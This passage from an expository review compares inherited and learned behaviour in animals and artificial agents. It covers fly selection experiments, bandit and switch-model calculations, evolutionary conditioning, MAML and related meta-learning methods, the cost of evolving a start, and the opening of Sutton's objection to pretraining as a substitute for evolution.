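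Even then, learning rarely evolved. Many lineages evolved flexible strategies for following trails that worked well enough without learning, so learning could add little. Pontes and colleagues also found that learning needed stable patterns as well as changing ones, because it grew out of simple reflexes that had evolved earlier. Learners in this experiment therefore relied a good deal on inherited traits, including a sense of which experiences were good or bad.

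### Breeding flies that learn

Experiments on insects have tested the theory with real selection. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes one that ran for 51 generations. In each generation, 150 fruit flies from each of eight selected and eight control populations spent nine hours in a dark cage. Each cage had two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the places in the selected populations' cages also contained quinine, which flies avoid. The flies in those cages laid only 1.8 per cent of their eggs there.

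Neither juice contained quinine for the next six hours. Mery bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the juice that had never contained quinine, so flies that still avoided the other juice left more offspring. The quinine was in the pineapple juice in odd-numbered generations and in the orange juice in even-numbered ones. An inborn preference for orange therefore helped in one generation and hurt in the next, while a fly's own experience was a good guide throughout its test. Control flies went through the same procedure without quinine, so they had nothing to learn from.

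From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the juice that had contained quinine hours earlier. They did the same with foods their ancestors had never encountered. Further tests showed that they learned faster and remembered better, but were no better at telling the juices apart and no more sensitive to quinine.

The improvement had drawbacks. Larvae from the selected populations competed less well than control larvae, whether or not they learned anything as adults. In a separate experiment, flies that had to learn every day laid fewer eggs than flies with nothing to learn. These drawbacks make the result more convincing. Selection in Mery's cages acted on the number of eggs in the right place, so learning could spread only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes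 a wasp experiment that is less informative on this point. The researchers bred only from females that chose the colour they had been trained on, and learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations, which shows how quickly learning can evolve when an experimenter selects for it directly.

Other fly experiments varied Stephens's conditions directly. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, controlled how reliable experience was and how constant the best action was. After 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved, as the comparison of r with f implies. In a second experiment, selection over 40 generations also changed what the flies learned most easily. Flies from environments where smell was the reliable signal became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the reverse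 held where colour was reliable.

Mery found that learning also improved in populations where the same juice was the right choice in every generation. This does not fit Stephens's simple theory, which predicts an inherited preference in that case, particularly as learning has disadvantages. A likely explanation is that the flies' inherited preference was still far from perfect. The f in the calculation is really the chance that the inherited choice is right, which depends on how far the preference has evolved as well as on how constant the world is. While the preference is still evolving, learning can compensate for its errors, as in the first stage of the Baldwin effect.

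### Two arms and a limited life

An agent must spend part of its life gaining experience, and the comparison of r with f leaves out this time. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, included it in a simple model called a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine.

An agent lives for T steps and pulls one of two arms at each. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm gives a random reward with mean μ, which stays fixed throughout the agent's life. Each agent's μ comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, so the uncertain arm is usually worse than the safe one but sometimes better. A large σₚ means that μ differs greatly between agents. Within a life, rewards from the uncertain arm vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ, and an agent needs many pulls to estimate its μ when σₗ is large.

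The agent tries the uncertain arm n times, estimates its mean, and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. The best number of trials, n*, is the n that maximises

−n + (T − n) × E[μ · p(μ̂ > 0)].

The first term is the reward lost by exploring, which averages 1 per trial because the average μ is −1. In the second term, μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n trials, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate is positive. If it is, the agent stays with the uncertain arm for the remaining T − n steps. E is the average over all the worlds an agent might be born into.

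If the payments have no noise, one trial reveals μ exactly. The agent then stays with the uncertain arm whenever μ is positive, and its average gain for each remaining step is

g = σₚ φ(1/σₚ) − [1 − Φ(1/σₚ)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The trial costs 1 and brings in (T − 1)g, so it pays only if

T > 1 + 1/g.

| Spread of the uncertain arm's mean (σₚ) | Lives in which it is the better arm | Gain per remaining step (g) | Learning pays in lives longer than |
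|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 13 steps |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 236 steps |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | About 560,000 steps |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 makes the required life about eighteen times as long, because the uncertain arm is better less often and by a smaller margin. In the last row, the worlds are so similar that an agent would need an extremely long life to justify even a single trial. The inherited behaviour is then right in almost every life, which is the familiar reason for inheriting it.

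### Worth learning, but too slow to learn

Noise can also make inheriting a behaviour better than learning it. If the spread of means stays at 1, the uncertain arm is still better in 16 per cent of lives, but if individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 3, a single trial gives the agent very little information. By the same formula, exploring is then worthwhile only in lives longer than about 367 steps, compared with 13 without noise, and the plan that breaks even in the shortest life uses nine trials.

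An agent that lives for 300 steps would gain about 25 points over its life if it knew its own μ at birth. But learning μ through trials would lose it more points than it gained, however many trials it ran, because its life is too short to make enough use of what it learned. It therefore does best to take the safe arm every time, although this is the wrong choice in about one life in six. This is true even though its world meets Stephens's conditions, since μ changes between lives but stays fixed within each one, and experience carries information about it.

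Lange and Sprekeler therefore conclude that inborn behaviours should include those too complex to learn within a reasonable time, as well as those that always work. This adds to the nativists' case, because it means that even a safe agent can be better off with a crude inherited rule if the accurate one takes most of its life to learn. Zador's examples of colts and spiders, which need to be competent soon after birth, can be read as being about danger alone.

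The theory describes an ideal agent that knows T, σₚ and σₗ. Lange and Sprekeler also tested whether trained networks would behave the same way. They used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next in their activity. Gradient descent changed the weights only between lives, but a network could still learn during its life by keeping a record of recent payments in its activity. This is meta-learning, with training over 30,000 lives in place of evolution.

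The trained networks matched the theory closely. For some combinations of spread and noise, they explored first and then settled on the better arm. For others, they took the safe arm from the start, even in lives where the uncertain arm was better. As T increased, more combinations produced networks that learned.

The change from one behaviour to the other was abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with lifetimes of 100 steps on a task near the boundary, where learning was slightly better in theory. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while the rest explored and learned. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

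The earlier example with noisy payments suggests why there is so little in between. In a life of 400 steps, nine trials lose 9 points and gain about 9.8, while one trial loses 1 point and gains about 0.03. A lineage that never explores would therefore do worse if it explored a little, but better if it explored a lot. Evolution by small steps could leave such a lineage with its inherited rule indefinitely. So the fact that a population has evolved an inborn behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is better than learning would have been, at least near the boundary.

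### A maze with three rewards

Lange and Sprekeler's second task is closer to foraging. An agent started in the corner of a 6 × 6 grid containing three invisible goals with different rewards, and returned to the start each time it reached one. The smallest reward was in the same place in every life. The medium reward could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven along the far edges. Both stayed in place during a life, so an agent that found one could go back to it repeatedly.

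Agents trained for short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward, a route they could inherit because it never changed. Agents with longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those with still longer lives searched for the largest. After finding it, they took a shorter route on later trips. Near the end of life, when too little time remained for another trip to a distant reward, they switched to the small one.

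The strategies were specific to the lifespan the agents were trained with. Agents did worse, relative to the time they had, when tested with much shorter or longer lives. An evolved start that suits one lifespan may therefore be a handicap in another. For example, an agent from a short-lived lineage may spend a long life on the small reward, and one from a long-lived lineage may still be exploring when its time runs out.

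In animals, the relation between lifespan and learning is more complicated. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies bred for better learning had shorter lives. Flies bred for long lives were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. A longer life may make learning more valuable, but in these flies the genes that favour one seem to impair the other. An artificial agent has no such conflict unless its designer builds one in, so the prediction should hold more consistently in simulation.

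### How much change it takes

An animal can inherit most of a behaviour and leave a few details to learning, unlike a bandit player, who either explores or does not. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, calculates how fast the world has to change before it is better to leave one more detail to learning. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that theorists mean different things by "change". Le defines it precisely, using Hinton and Nowlan's network of 20 switches with a target that can move. In each generation, with probability ψ, one randomly chosen switch needs the opposite setting from before.

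Consider an agent with L loci, of which q are open to learning and the rest held the correct settings before any change. Let F(q) be its expected fitness if none of its inherited settings has become wrong. A change hits one of its L − q inherited settings with probability ψ(L − q)/L. The agent can then never succeed, and its fitness is 1. Its overall expected fitness is therefore

[1 − ψ(L − q)/L] × F(q) + ψ(L − q)/L.

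Now leave one more locus open. The agent takes longer to learn, which lowers its fitness by C(q) = F(q) − F(q + 1), but there is one inherited setting fewer for a change to spoil. Subtracting the expected fitness with q open loci from that with q + 1 gives

(ψ/L) × [F(q + 1) − 1] − [1 − ψ(L − q)/L] × C(q).

The first part is the benefit of the extra open locus, and it is zero if ψ is zero. The second part is the cost. Selection favours the extra open locus when the benefit is at least as large as the cost, which happens when

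ψ ≥ L C(q) / [F(q + 1) − 1 + (L − q) C(q)].

With 20 loci, up to 1,000 trials and unaided guessing, an agent with one open locus has an expected fitness of 19.962, and an agent with two has 19.924. C(1) is therefore 0.038, and the threshold is

20 × 0.038 / (18.924 + 19 × 0.038) ≈ 0.039,

or about one change every 26 generations.

| Loci already open | Average trials now | Average trials with one more open | Rate of change needed per generation |
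|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 128 | 251 | More than 1 |

Once five loci are open, the target must change almost every other generation to justify opening a sixth. With seven open, no rate of change is high enough, since ψ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. So even in a very changeable world, an agent that learns by blind guessing should inherit more than half of this behaviour. The inherited part would sometimes be wrong, but the agent could not learn the whole behaviour in time. Le's agents and the short-lived bandit players rely on inheritance for the same reason.

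### Populations that could not keep up

Le tested the theory in simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 400 generations, usually with twelve runs for each setting. Some agents guessed unaided, while others could also learn socially by observing ten successful agents from the previous generation. These observers saw each switch correctly 90 per cent of the time and biased their guesses towards what they had seen.

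The populations without social learning almost never survived long enough for a test of the formula's thresholds. When the target never changed, all of them kept the solution. When it changed every 200 generations on average, only a quarter did, and when it changed every 100, none did. Le calls such a population collapsed, meaning that hardly any agent still finds the target. In the few surviving runs, selection acted against open loci, as the formula predicts for such slow change. The threshold of 0.04 is well above the rates of change these populations could survive.

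Collapse was so common partly because the model has no mutation. Selection and drift leave every agent with the same inherited setting at most loci. If the target then changes at one of these loci, no agent has the new setting or an open switch there, and no descendant can acquire either. A population with mutation might recover from a single change, so these simulations exaggerate how fragile inherited behaviour is. But they do illustrate a real problem, which is that selection over many generations with a stable target removes the flexibility a lineage would need when the target next changes.

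Social learning changed the outcome by reducing the number of trials agents needed to get their open loci right. In one of Le's settings, where agents also gave extra weight to the majority, each guess at a locus was right about 87 per cent of the time. An agent with 18 open loci then needs only a dozen or so trials on average, compared with about 262,000 for unaided guessing. Populations with this setting that began with 80 per cent of their loci open survived in every run, even when the target changed every four generations. Almost all of those that began with 20 per cent open collapsed when the target changed every 20 generations.

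Le measured selection directly by comparing the fitness of agents with more and fewer open loci in the same generation. With a fixed target, selection acted against open loci in all 132 runs of the main experiment, whatever the strength of social learning. With a changing target and strong enough social learning, selection began to favour them. In the setting just described, this happened between 0.08 and 0.12 changes per generation. The formula's prediction of 0.04 was too low, partly because it does not account for the previous generation's example being out of date just after a change. The formula gave the right direction of selection in 38 of the 43 conditions with enough surviving runs to judge.

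Le concludes that environmental change is the only reason to stay flexible, and that social learning only reduces the disadvantage of flexibility. In the formula, social learning matters only because it raises the chance that a guess is right, so any other improvement in learning with that effect would also lower the threshold. The value of a blank start therefore depends on how good the learner is. A poor learner should inherit most of its behaviour in a world where a good learner could do well inheriting much less.

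The all-or-nothing reward in this task limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. A forager with one outdated habit would usually still find some food, so inheriting its behaviour would be less risky than in Le's model. However, the forager could also learn faster.

### What this predicts for foragers

The theory predicts that a forager's responses to permanent features of the world will become inborn as long as learning carries some penalty. In Ackley and Littman's long runs, approaching plants became inborn, which fits this prediction because plants were always food in that world. Le's genetic programs came to depend on their learners even though their task never changed, but this does not contradict the theory, because learning carried no penalty for them.

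MiniWorld provides little evidence about when a forager should learn facts about its world. Its learners won even though the food patch never moved, which seems to contradict Stephens's argument. But that argument assumes that an agent could inherit the right behaviour, and MiniWorld's fixed networks could not do so on the hardest maps.

Where the best behaviour does vary, learning should have the advantage. The closest test is Nolfi and Parisi's experiment with robots in arenas that had either dark or bright walls, in which the learners did better. The foragers that Giannakakis and colleagues evolved also came to rely on learning, but the researchers had deliberately made their inborn knowledge unreliable, so the experiment does not show at what point learning becomes advantageous.

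Lange and Sprekeler's maze results support the prediction that longer-lived foragers should explore more. The main comparisons of evolved and blank-slate foragers do not test this prediction, because each used a single lifespan. A simple test would be to run MiniWorld with lifespans of 500 and 50,000 steps. Its agents would first need a signal from eating, because without one a longer life would give them no more information about food.

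The theory also implies that the same forager may do better to inherit one behaviour and learn another. In the earlier example of berry bushes, an agent born with a rule of staying four minutes at each bush would lose less than 3 per cent of its food where bushes are two minutes apart, and nothing where they are six minutes apart. Learning which world it was in would be worthwhile only if the agent lost very little food by doing so. A wrong inborn preference for the colour of food, however, could make every meal poisonous. If both the distance between bushes and the colour of food varied from one generation to the next, a short-lived forager should inherit its rule for leaving and learn what to eat.

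## Whether an evolved start speeds up learning, and at what cost

A forager with a short life can leave more to learning if it learns quickly. An evolved start might speed up its learning even if the start contains none of the finished behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues found only limited signs of this, since their compressed networks performed better than random ones at first but often improved no faster. Midler and Pan Vazquez, by contrast, report networks that perform no better than untrained ones at first but then learn almost eleven times as fast. However, evolving such a start takes a great deal of training, which comparisons with blank slates usually leave out.

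### Evolutionary conditioning

Midler and Pan Vazquez call their method evolutionary conditioning. Every generation goes through the same four steps:

1. Gradient descent trains each network briefly on the task.
2. The researchers score each network after this training.
3. The networks with the best scores become parents.
4. Each child receives the weights its parent had before training, plus random noise.

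Selection therefore favours weights that lead to a good score after a little training, whatever the network can do beforehand.

The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. The conditioned networks evolved for 2,000 generations, with 100 episodes of training in each life.

| Network | Average steps balanced, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.9 |
| After evolutionary conditioning | 5.3 |
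| After a genetic algorithm without learning | 1,000 |
| After gradient descent from random weights | 1,000 |

The conditioned network did not perform significantly better than an untrained one (first two rows), but its behaviour had changed. When Midler and Pan Vazquez gave the networks 10,000 random situations, the conditioned one agreed with the successful ones about whether to push left or right more often than chance. They interpret this as latent learning, meaning knowledge that does not yet show in performance. They could have tested this directly by training the conditioned network further to see whether it learned to balance the pole sooner, but they measured learning speed only on their second task.

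In that task, a network learned the attributes of a small set of plants and animals. Over 4,000 generations of conditioning, its error stayed flat or rose. Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained networks from every 250th generation with gradient descent until they reached a fixed standard. The training needed fell steadily, from 1,597 epochs (passes through the data) for a random start to 148 for the last generation.

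The conditioned networks also learned all the distinctions at once, whereas an ordinary network first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally one item from another. Le calls this kind of change "evolving learnability". Le's genetic programs also improved only in combination with their learners.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than it appears from the figures. Learning times from the random starts varied, with a standard deviation of 159 epochs, but every repeat from the last generation took exactly 148 epochs. Those repeats may all have begun from the same evolved network. If so, the paper's p-value (below 5 × 10⁻³⁸) does not show whether a second evolutionary run would produce an equally fast learner.

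### What the reviewers questioned

The journal eLife published Midler and Pan Vazquez's unrevised study in 2026, along with two reviews. Its editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete, and found it unclear how much the models differed from earlier ones.

The first reviewer asked how much of the speed-up came from selection. The paper has no null model, a control that runs the same process without selection. The reviewer suggested training a network briefly, adding noise and repeating, but that control would be Lamarckian because it would pass on trained weights. A closer match would keep every step of the method but choose the parents at random.

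There is a specific reason to want this control. If every generation adds noise with standard deviation σ and nothing is selected, the changes add up to a random walk. After g generations, their standard deviation is

σ√g,

or about 63σ after 4,000 generations. Conditioned networks may therefore simply have larger weights than newly made ones. In small networks with several layers, larger starting weights can speed up learning by themselves, because gradients are close to zero when all the weights are tiny. They can also blur the usual order in which a network learns broad and fine distinctions. Mutation alone might thus explain part of the result.

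The second reviewer focused on the settings. With no training during life, the method becomes an ordinary genetic algorithm, and with enough training it is close to gradient descent. Both solve the task, so the flat error must depend on how much training each network gets. The reviewer noted that conditioning seemed to use 100 training steps while the evolved networks needed 100 to 200 to succeed, which suggests that a small change in this setting could have altered the main finding. Only three networks in each generation appeared to become parents, which the reviewer thought was far fewer than usual.

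This reviewer also suggested why learning was faster. Evolution may have pushed the network's internal codes for the items far apart, so that gradient descent only had to attach the right attributes to each code. The speed-up would then be real, but the network would not need to have inherited any knowledge of how plants and animals are related.

Both reviewers doubted the paper's framing. The first pointed out that evolution should prepare a learner for a range of tasks, whereas each of these networks evolved for one. The second argued that the method, evolutionary conditioning, was a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan's agents had already inherited a starting point that did not include what their parents learned, and machine-learning researchers had since developed very similar methods.

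### Finding a start by gradient

The best known of these methods is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It is a form of meta-learning, or training across many tasks so that learning each new one becomes faster. For a task i with error Lᵢ, one step of ordinary learning changes the starting weights θ to

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

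where α is the step size. MAML looks for the θ that makes the total error after this step, ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), as small as possible. It does this by gradient descent too, working out how a small change in the starting weights would affect the error after learning. No population is involved.

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ. In task A the error is θ²/2, so the best weight is 0. In task B the error is 9(θ − 10)²/2, so the best weight is 10 and the error rises nine times as steeply. With a step size of 0.1, one learning step covers 10 per cent of the distance to the best weight in task A and 90 per cent in task B.

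| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the best choice without learning | 45 | 32.85 |
| 1, MAML's choice | 365 | 4.05 |

MAML places its start close to task A's answer because a learner can reach task B's answer quickly from far away. This start performs eight times worse than the other start before learning, but eight times better after one learning step. A newborn can therefore perform badly because selection or training has prepared it to learn, which makes Midler and Pan Vazquez's result less paradoxical.

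But the example depends on having two tasks. If there were only task A, the best start would be 0, which already solves it. Evolutionary conditioning used one fixed task, so its best start would also be weights that already solve the task. Its networks remained incompetent after thousands of generations, which suggests that selection was searching poorly, since a better search should have found weights that performed well at birth and needed little training.

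Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot called an ant. In each task the robot had to run at a particular speed or in a particular direction, which it could learn only from its reward. Robots with MAML's starting weights performed well after two or three learning steps, far ahead of robots with random weights. Each learning step usually used 20 attempts of 200 time steps, so three learning steps took about 12,000 time steps. Finn and colleagues tuned the step size by hand for the random starts, which makes the comparison fairer than many, but they did not count the experience MAML had used to find its starting weights.

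The tasks were also close variations on one another. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared methods on more varied tasks and found that ordinary training on many tasks followed by fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning, usually with less computation.

### Evolution in place of the gradient

MAML's calculation is difficult in reinforcement learning, because it needs second derivatives of a reward that depends on random actions. Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, avoided it with an evolution strategy, a method that estimates which way to move the weights from the scores of randomly altered copies. Each copy i has the weights θ + σgᵢ, where gᵢ is random noise. It adapts to a task and then receives a score vᵢ. The starting weights change by

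θ ← θ + (β/σn) Σ vᵢgᵢ,

where n is the number of copies and β the step size. Alterations that lead to good scores after adaptation thus count for more. As in evolutionary conditioning, the adapted weights affect the next start only through the scores.

In Song and colleagues' main experiments with ES-MAML, each agent adapts by a second evolution strategy or by hill-climbing, rather than by gradient descent, which the eLife reviewer described as the method's inner learning process. ES-MAML therefore matches evolutionary conditioning less closely than the review implies.

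The evolutionary version of MAML did as well as or better than the gradient version when robots had to learn whether to run forwards or backwards, but generally did worse when they had to learn a target speed. It was also more stable when an agent had only a few attempts to adapt, although it uses much less information. From five attempts of 200 steps each, it uses five total scores, while the gradient version uses 1,000 pairs of situations and actions.

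In one of their tasks, which is similar to foraging, an agent in a square has to find out which corner contains the reward, and senses no reward until it is close. With 20 attempts, the evolved agents learned to explore and go to the right corner. When the researchers added heavy penalties for going to the wrong corner, agents that adapted by an evolution strategy did much worse, because a random change could send them into a penalty or make them stop exploring. Agents that adapted by hill-climbing coped because they rejected any change that lowered their score. The best evolved starting point therefore depends on how the agent will learn.

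The closest precedent is a DeepMind study, *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018), which evolved starting weights for networks that learn by gradient descent. Offspring inherited these starting weights without the changes made by learning. In the first experiment, each network had to fit a sine wave after seeing ten points on it and taking five learning steps. The wave's height and position differed from one lifetime to the next. The evolved networks learned about as well as networks trained with MAML. Their output was already a sine wave before any learning, so they only had to learn the height and position.

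### The cheetah experiments

Fernando and colleagues then compared three populations of simulated cheetahs. The first evolved without learning. The second learned with Darwinian inheritance, so each cheetah returned to its inherited weights before every episode. The third learned with Lamarckian inheritance, so each cheetah carried what it learned into the next episode and passed it on to its offspring.

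| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at a target speed, which rises slightly each episode | Lamarckian | Darwinian with learning | No learning |
| Run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes | Darwinian with learning | No learning | Lamarckian |

The order of the episodes explains much of this. On the speed task, the policy a cheetah had just learned was a good start for the next target, which was only 0.2 higher. On the direction task, the policy it had just learned was the worst possible start, and the Lamarckian cheetahs ended up able to run only backwards. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance suits a narrow range of tasks and Darwinian inheritance a broad or quickly changing one. The evidence for the claim about Darwinian inheritance is weak, because the direction task had only five runs: two for each kind of inheritance and one without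 learning.

Evolution also set the cheetahs' learning rates. On the direction task, these rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 with Darwinian inheritance and fell to about 0.00001 with Lamarckian inheritance. The Darwinian cheetahs evolved to learn faster, and their behaviour did not become innate, since no fixed behaviour could suit both directions. The genome also contained the cheetah's set of movements and other learning settings, so the starting weights may account for only part of the improvement. The researchers did not compare the evolved cheetahs with ones that learned from random weights.

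How much the agents learn in each life also matters. In an early experiment that Fernando and colleagues describe, Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved starting weights for networks that learned to read digits. Evolution was slow when the networks had too little training to benefit from a good start, and also when they had so much that they could learn well from any start. Varying the amount of training at random gave faster progress than any fixed amount. Midler and Pan Vazquez might have got quite different results if they had varied the amount of training in their experiment.

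*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) found little difference between Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance on tasks such as balancing a pole and walking on two legs. It attributes most of the benefit to agents adapting during an episode, and little to passing those changes on to offspring.

### Learngenes

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, used Lamarckian inheritance to produce a faster learner. They simulated ants that had to cross an arena full of steps, bumps, hills or rubble. Each generation had 50 ants, and each ant learned for 50 episodes. The researchers then drew the ants in groups of three, took layers from the trained network of each group's winner and put the best of these layers in a gene pool. Each newborn ant received copies of some layers from the pool and random weights in the rest of its network.

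After 100 generations, only the last two layers of the network that controls movement were still reliably spreading through the population. Feng and colleagues call these layers learngenes. A newborn with learngenes moved slowly towards the finishing line before it had learned anything, and its penalty for needlessly large movements was 7 per cent of a random newborn's. On all four kinds of obstacle, it reached a given reward at least 100 episodes sooner than an ant that started from scratch. It also learned faster on four new kinds of obstacle.

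These ants therefore started ahead of the blank slates and improved faster, with the same reward and learning method. But the inherited layers had been through up to 5,000 episodes of learning along a single line of descent (100 generations of 50 episodes). Feng and colleagues had no control that passed on layers from randomly chosen ants, so it is unclear how much selection added to this accumulated learning.

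### When evolution pays for itself

Suppose that evolving a start takes E units of experience, and that an agent with this start needs s fewer units than a blank slate to reach the same standard. If M agents use the start, they save Ms units between them. Evolution reduces the total only if

M > E/s.

For evolutionary conditioning, s is 1,597 − 148 = 1,449 epochs. If each training step is one pass through the data, a population of N networks that each train for 100 steps uses 400,000N epochs in 4,000 generations. The break-even point is therefore

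400,000N/1,449 ≈ 276N learners.

| Networks in each generation | Epochs used by evolution | Learners needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 million | About 2,800 |
| 50 | 20 million | About 13,800 |
| 100 | 40 million | About 27,600 |

Each generation used 100N training epochs and shortened a later learner's training by about 0.36 epochs on average. Even a single line of descent used 400,000 epochs, enough to train 250 networks from random weights.

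On the pole task, gradient descent from random weights reached a perfect score in 2,000 episodes. A single line of descent under evolutionary conditioning used 200,000 episodes, enough to train 100 networks to a perfect score by gradient descent, and produced a network that could not balance the pole. The researchers did not measure how much training the evolved start would have saved, so the break-even point is unknown.

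Learngenes did better. Feng and colleagues evolved them over 100 generations of 50 ants, with 50 episodes per ant, for a total of 250,000 episodes. Each later ant saved at least 100 episodes, so the savings matched the episodes used for evolution after at most 2,500 ants.

In Le's MiniWorld, the blank slates never reached the evolved learners' level, and with random teachers they probably would not have done so in a longer life either. MiniWorld therefore provides no value of s. Evolution used 10 million agent-steps, 2,000 times the 5,000 steps of a single blank-slate life. If a blank slate could have reached the evolved learners' level by the end of its life, an evolved start could have saved it at most 5,000 steps, and at least 2,000 agents would have had to use that start to save as many steps as evolution used.

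Le's blank-slate population also used 10 million agent-steps in total, because each new generation lived as long as an evolved one. The populations had equal amounts of experience, but the blank slates amounted to 2,000 separate attempts that could not build on one another.

Whether a break-even point of several thousand is high depends on who will use the evolved start. A company can copy a network into millions of machines, which makes E negligible per machine. A researcher who needs one good forager would do better to let it learn for longer. The break-even point also depends on what each episode costs. If Feng and colleagues' ants evolved in simulation and then learned as real robots, and one real episode cost as much as 1,000 simulated ones, evolution would break even after three robots.

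The evolved start also has to stay useful long enough to save as much as it took to evolve. At 50 births per generation, it takes 50 generations for 2,500 ants to be born. If the terrain changes before then so that the inherited layers no longer help, the start never saves that much.

This accounting explains some of the disagreement between nativists and empiricists. Zador compares newborn animals with untrained networks and counts only what each needs from then on. That is reasonable for a colt, which benefits from its ancestors' experience without any effort of its own. An engineer who takes Sutton's advice has a fixed amount of computing and must also count what was used to evolve the ancestors. An evolved network can therefore learn much faster than an untrained one and still be a waste of computing overall.

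### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test of whether evolution is an efficient way to make a learner would give evolved and blank-slate agents the same reward, the same tuning effort and the same total experience, including that of every ancestor and failed relative. If evolution chooses the learning rate of one group, as it did for Fernando and colleagues' cheetahs, the blank slates need an equally thorough search for theirs. If researchers try ten settings before evolution works, the unsuccessful runs should be counted in E.

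None of these studies holds all three equal. Fernando and colleagues gave their evolving population and MAML the same number of data points on the sine-wave task, but up to 100 networks trained on each point, so evolution still used far more computing. Embodied agents cannot share data in this way, because each agent's actions determine what it senses. On the cheetah tasks, a single test of a population of 500 took 15 million time steps, more than MiniWorld's entire evolution.

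Song and colleagues compared two versions of their method by total attempts but did not include a blank-slate learner. De Bruin and colleagues gave each robot 50 learning trials of 500 steps, whether its inheritance was Darwinian or Lamarckian, but did not count its ancestors' trials toward that total.

Pagliuca came closer by giving every method the same amount of computation. However, his experiments used Lamarckian inheritance, and hill-climbing is a weaker learning method than the gradient methods that most blank-slate agents use.

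The learning budget can also decide the result. In *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026), simulated robots that learned without inheriting anything their parents had learned did little better than the best of 30 random controllers when their budget was small, but clearly beat random controllers when it was larger. A comparison will therefore tend to favour inheritance if newborns have very little time to learn, and learning if they have a lot.

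*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) has the most careful controls, and uses a simulated ecology that resembles a very simple foraging world. Individuals on a 32 × 32 grid could rest, harvest the food on their own square or divide. Each individual learned the value of these actions in 128 situations, and its offspring inherited part of what it had learned. A population counted as established if it filled at least 95 per cent of the grid in five successive checks.

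Wu and colleagues allowed each population 512 inherited changes of equal size. In one population, the changes followed what the parents had learned, while in the controls they were random.

| Inherited changes | Runs that became established | Average time, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent learned | 20 of 20 | 2,290 |
| Random preferences in the situations the parent learned about | 18 of 20 | 7,160 |
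| The parent's changes, shuffled across all situations | 2 of 20 | Not comparable |
| Random changes everywhere | 0 of 20 | Did not establish |

(The times count a run that never became established as 20,000 rounds.) Inheritance seems essential when compared with either of the last two controls, but it mainly saves time when compared with the control in the second row. About a quarter of the weaker controls' changes, measured by squared size, affected situations that could never occur, so these controls were less likely to succeed from the start. This illustrates why evolutionary conditioning needs a null model and why the choice of null model matters.

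Wu and colleagues also tested whether newborns benefited from their inherited action preferences by erasing them in agents born after the 512 changes had run out. Only 6 of 20 populations then became established, compared with all 20 when newborns kept their preferences. Raising the newborns' learning rate from 0.2 to 0.8 made up for much of the loss, so inheritance partly substituted for faster learning.

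Even this study does not equalise total experience, because a population that spreads sooner has more members, all of which learn. Inheritance is also Lamarckian, so the experiment cannot show what Darwinian selection would have achieved with the same resources.

For foragers, a fair version of MiniWorld would reward every agent for eating and compare two ways of using 10 million steps. One would divide the steps among 2,000 short lives linked by selection. The other would give them all to a single agent that started as a blank slate and learned throughout, in the same variety of worlds. The experimenter would then put agents from both conditions in a new world and measure how quickly they learned to feed. By then, the single agent would no longer have random weights and would in effect be a pretrained network.

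## Whether pretraining can stand in for evolution

Many capable robots begin with a pretrained network. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), most work on giving robots a useful starting policy uses weights pretrained on images and text, or on video. Training on robot demonstrations then makes the network a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its weights at the start of robot training are neither random nor evolved. In 2025 Sutton and Karpathy disagreed publicly about whether pretraining can do for a machine what evolution does for an animal.

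### Sutton's objection

In his interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel made the usual case for pretraining. He argued that imitating people gives a model a prior, meaning a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem. With that prior, the model gets some answers right when it starts acting for itself, and it can learn from those successes.

Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about something the learner can later check. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an initial belief about it can turn out right or wrong. He thinks language models have no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. Patel answered that predicting the next word is a goal, but Sutton disagreed because the predictions do not influence which words arrive.

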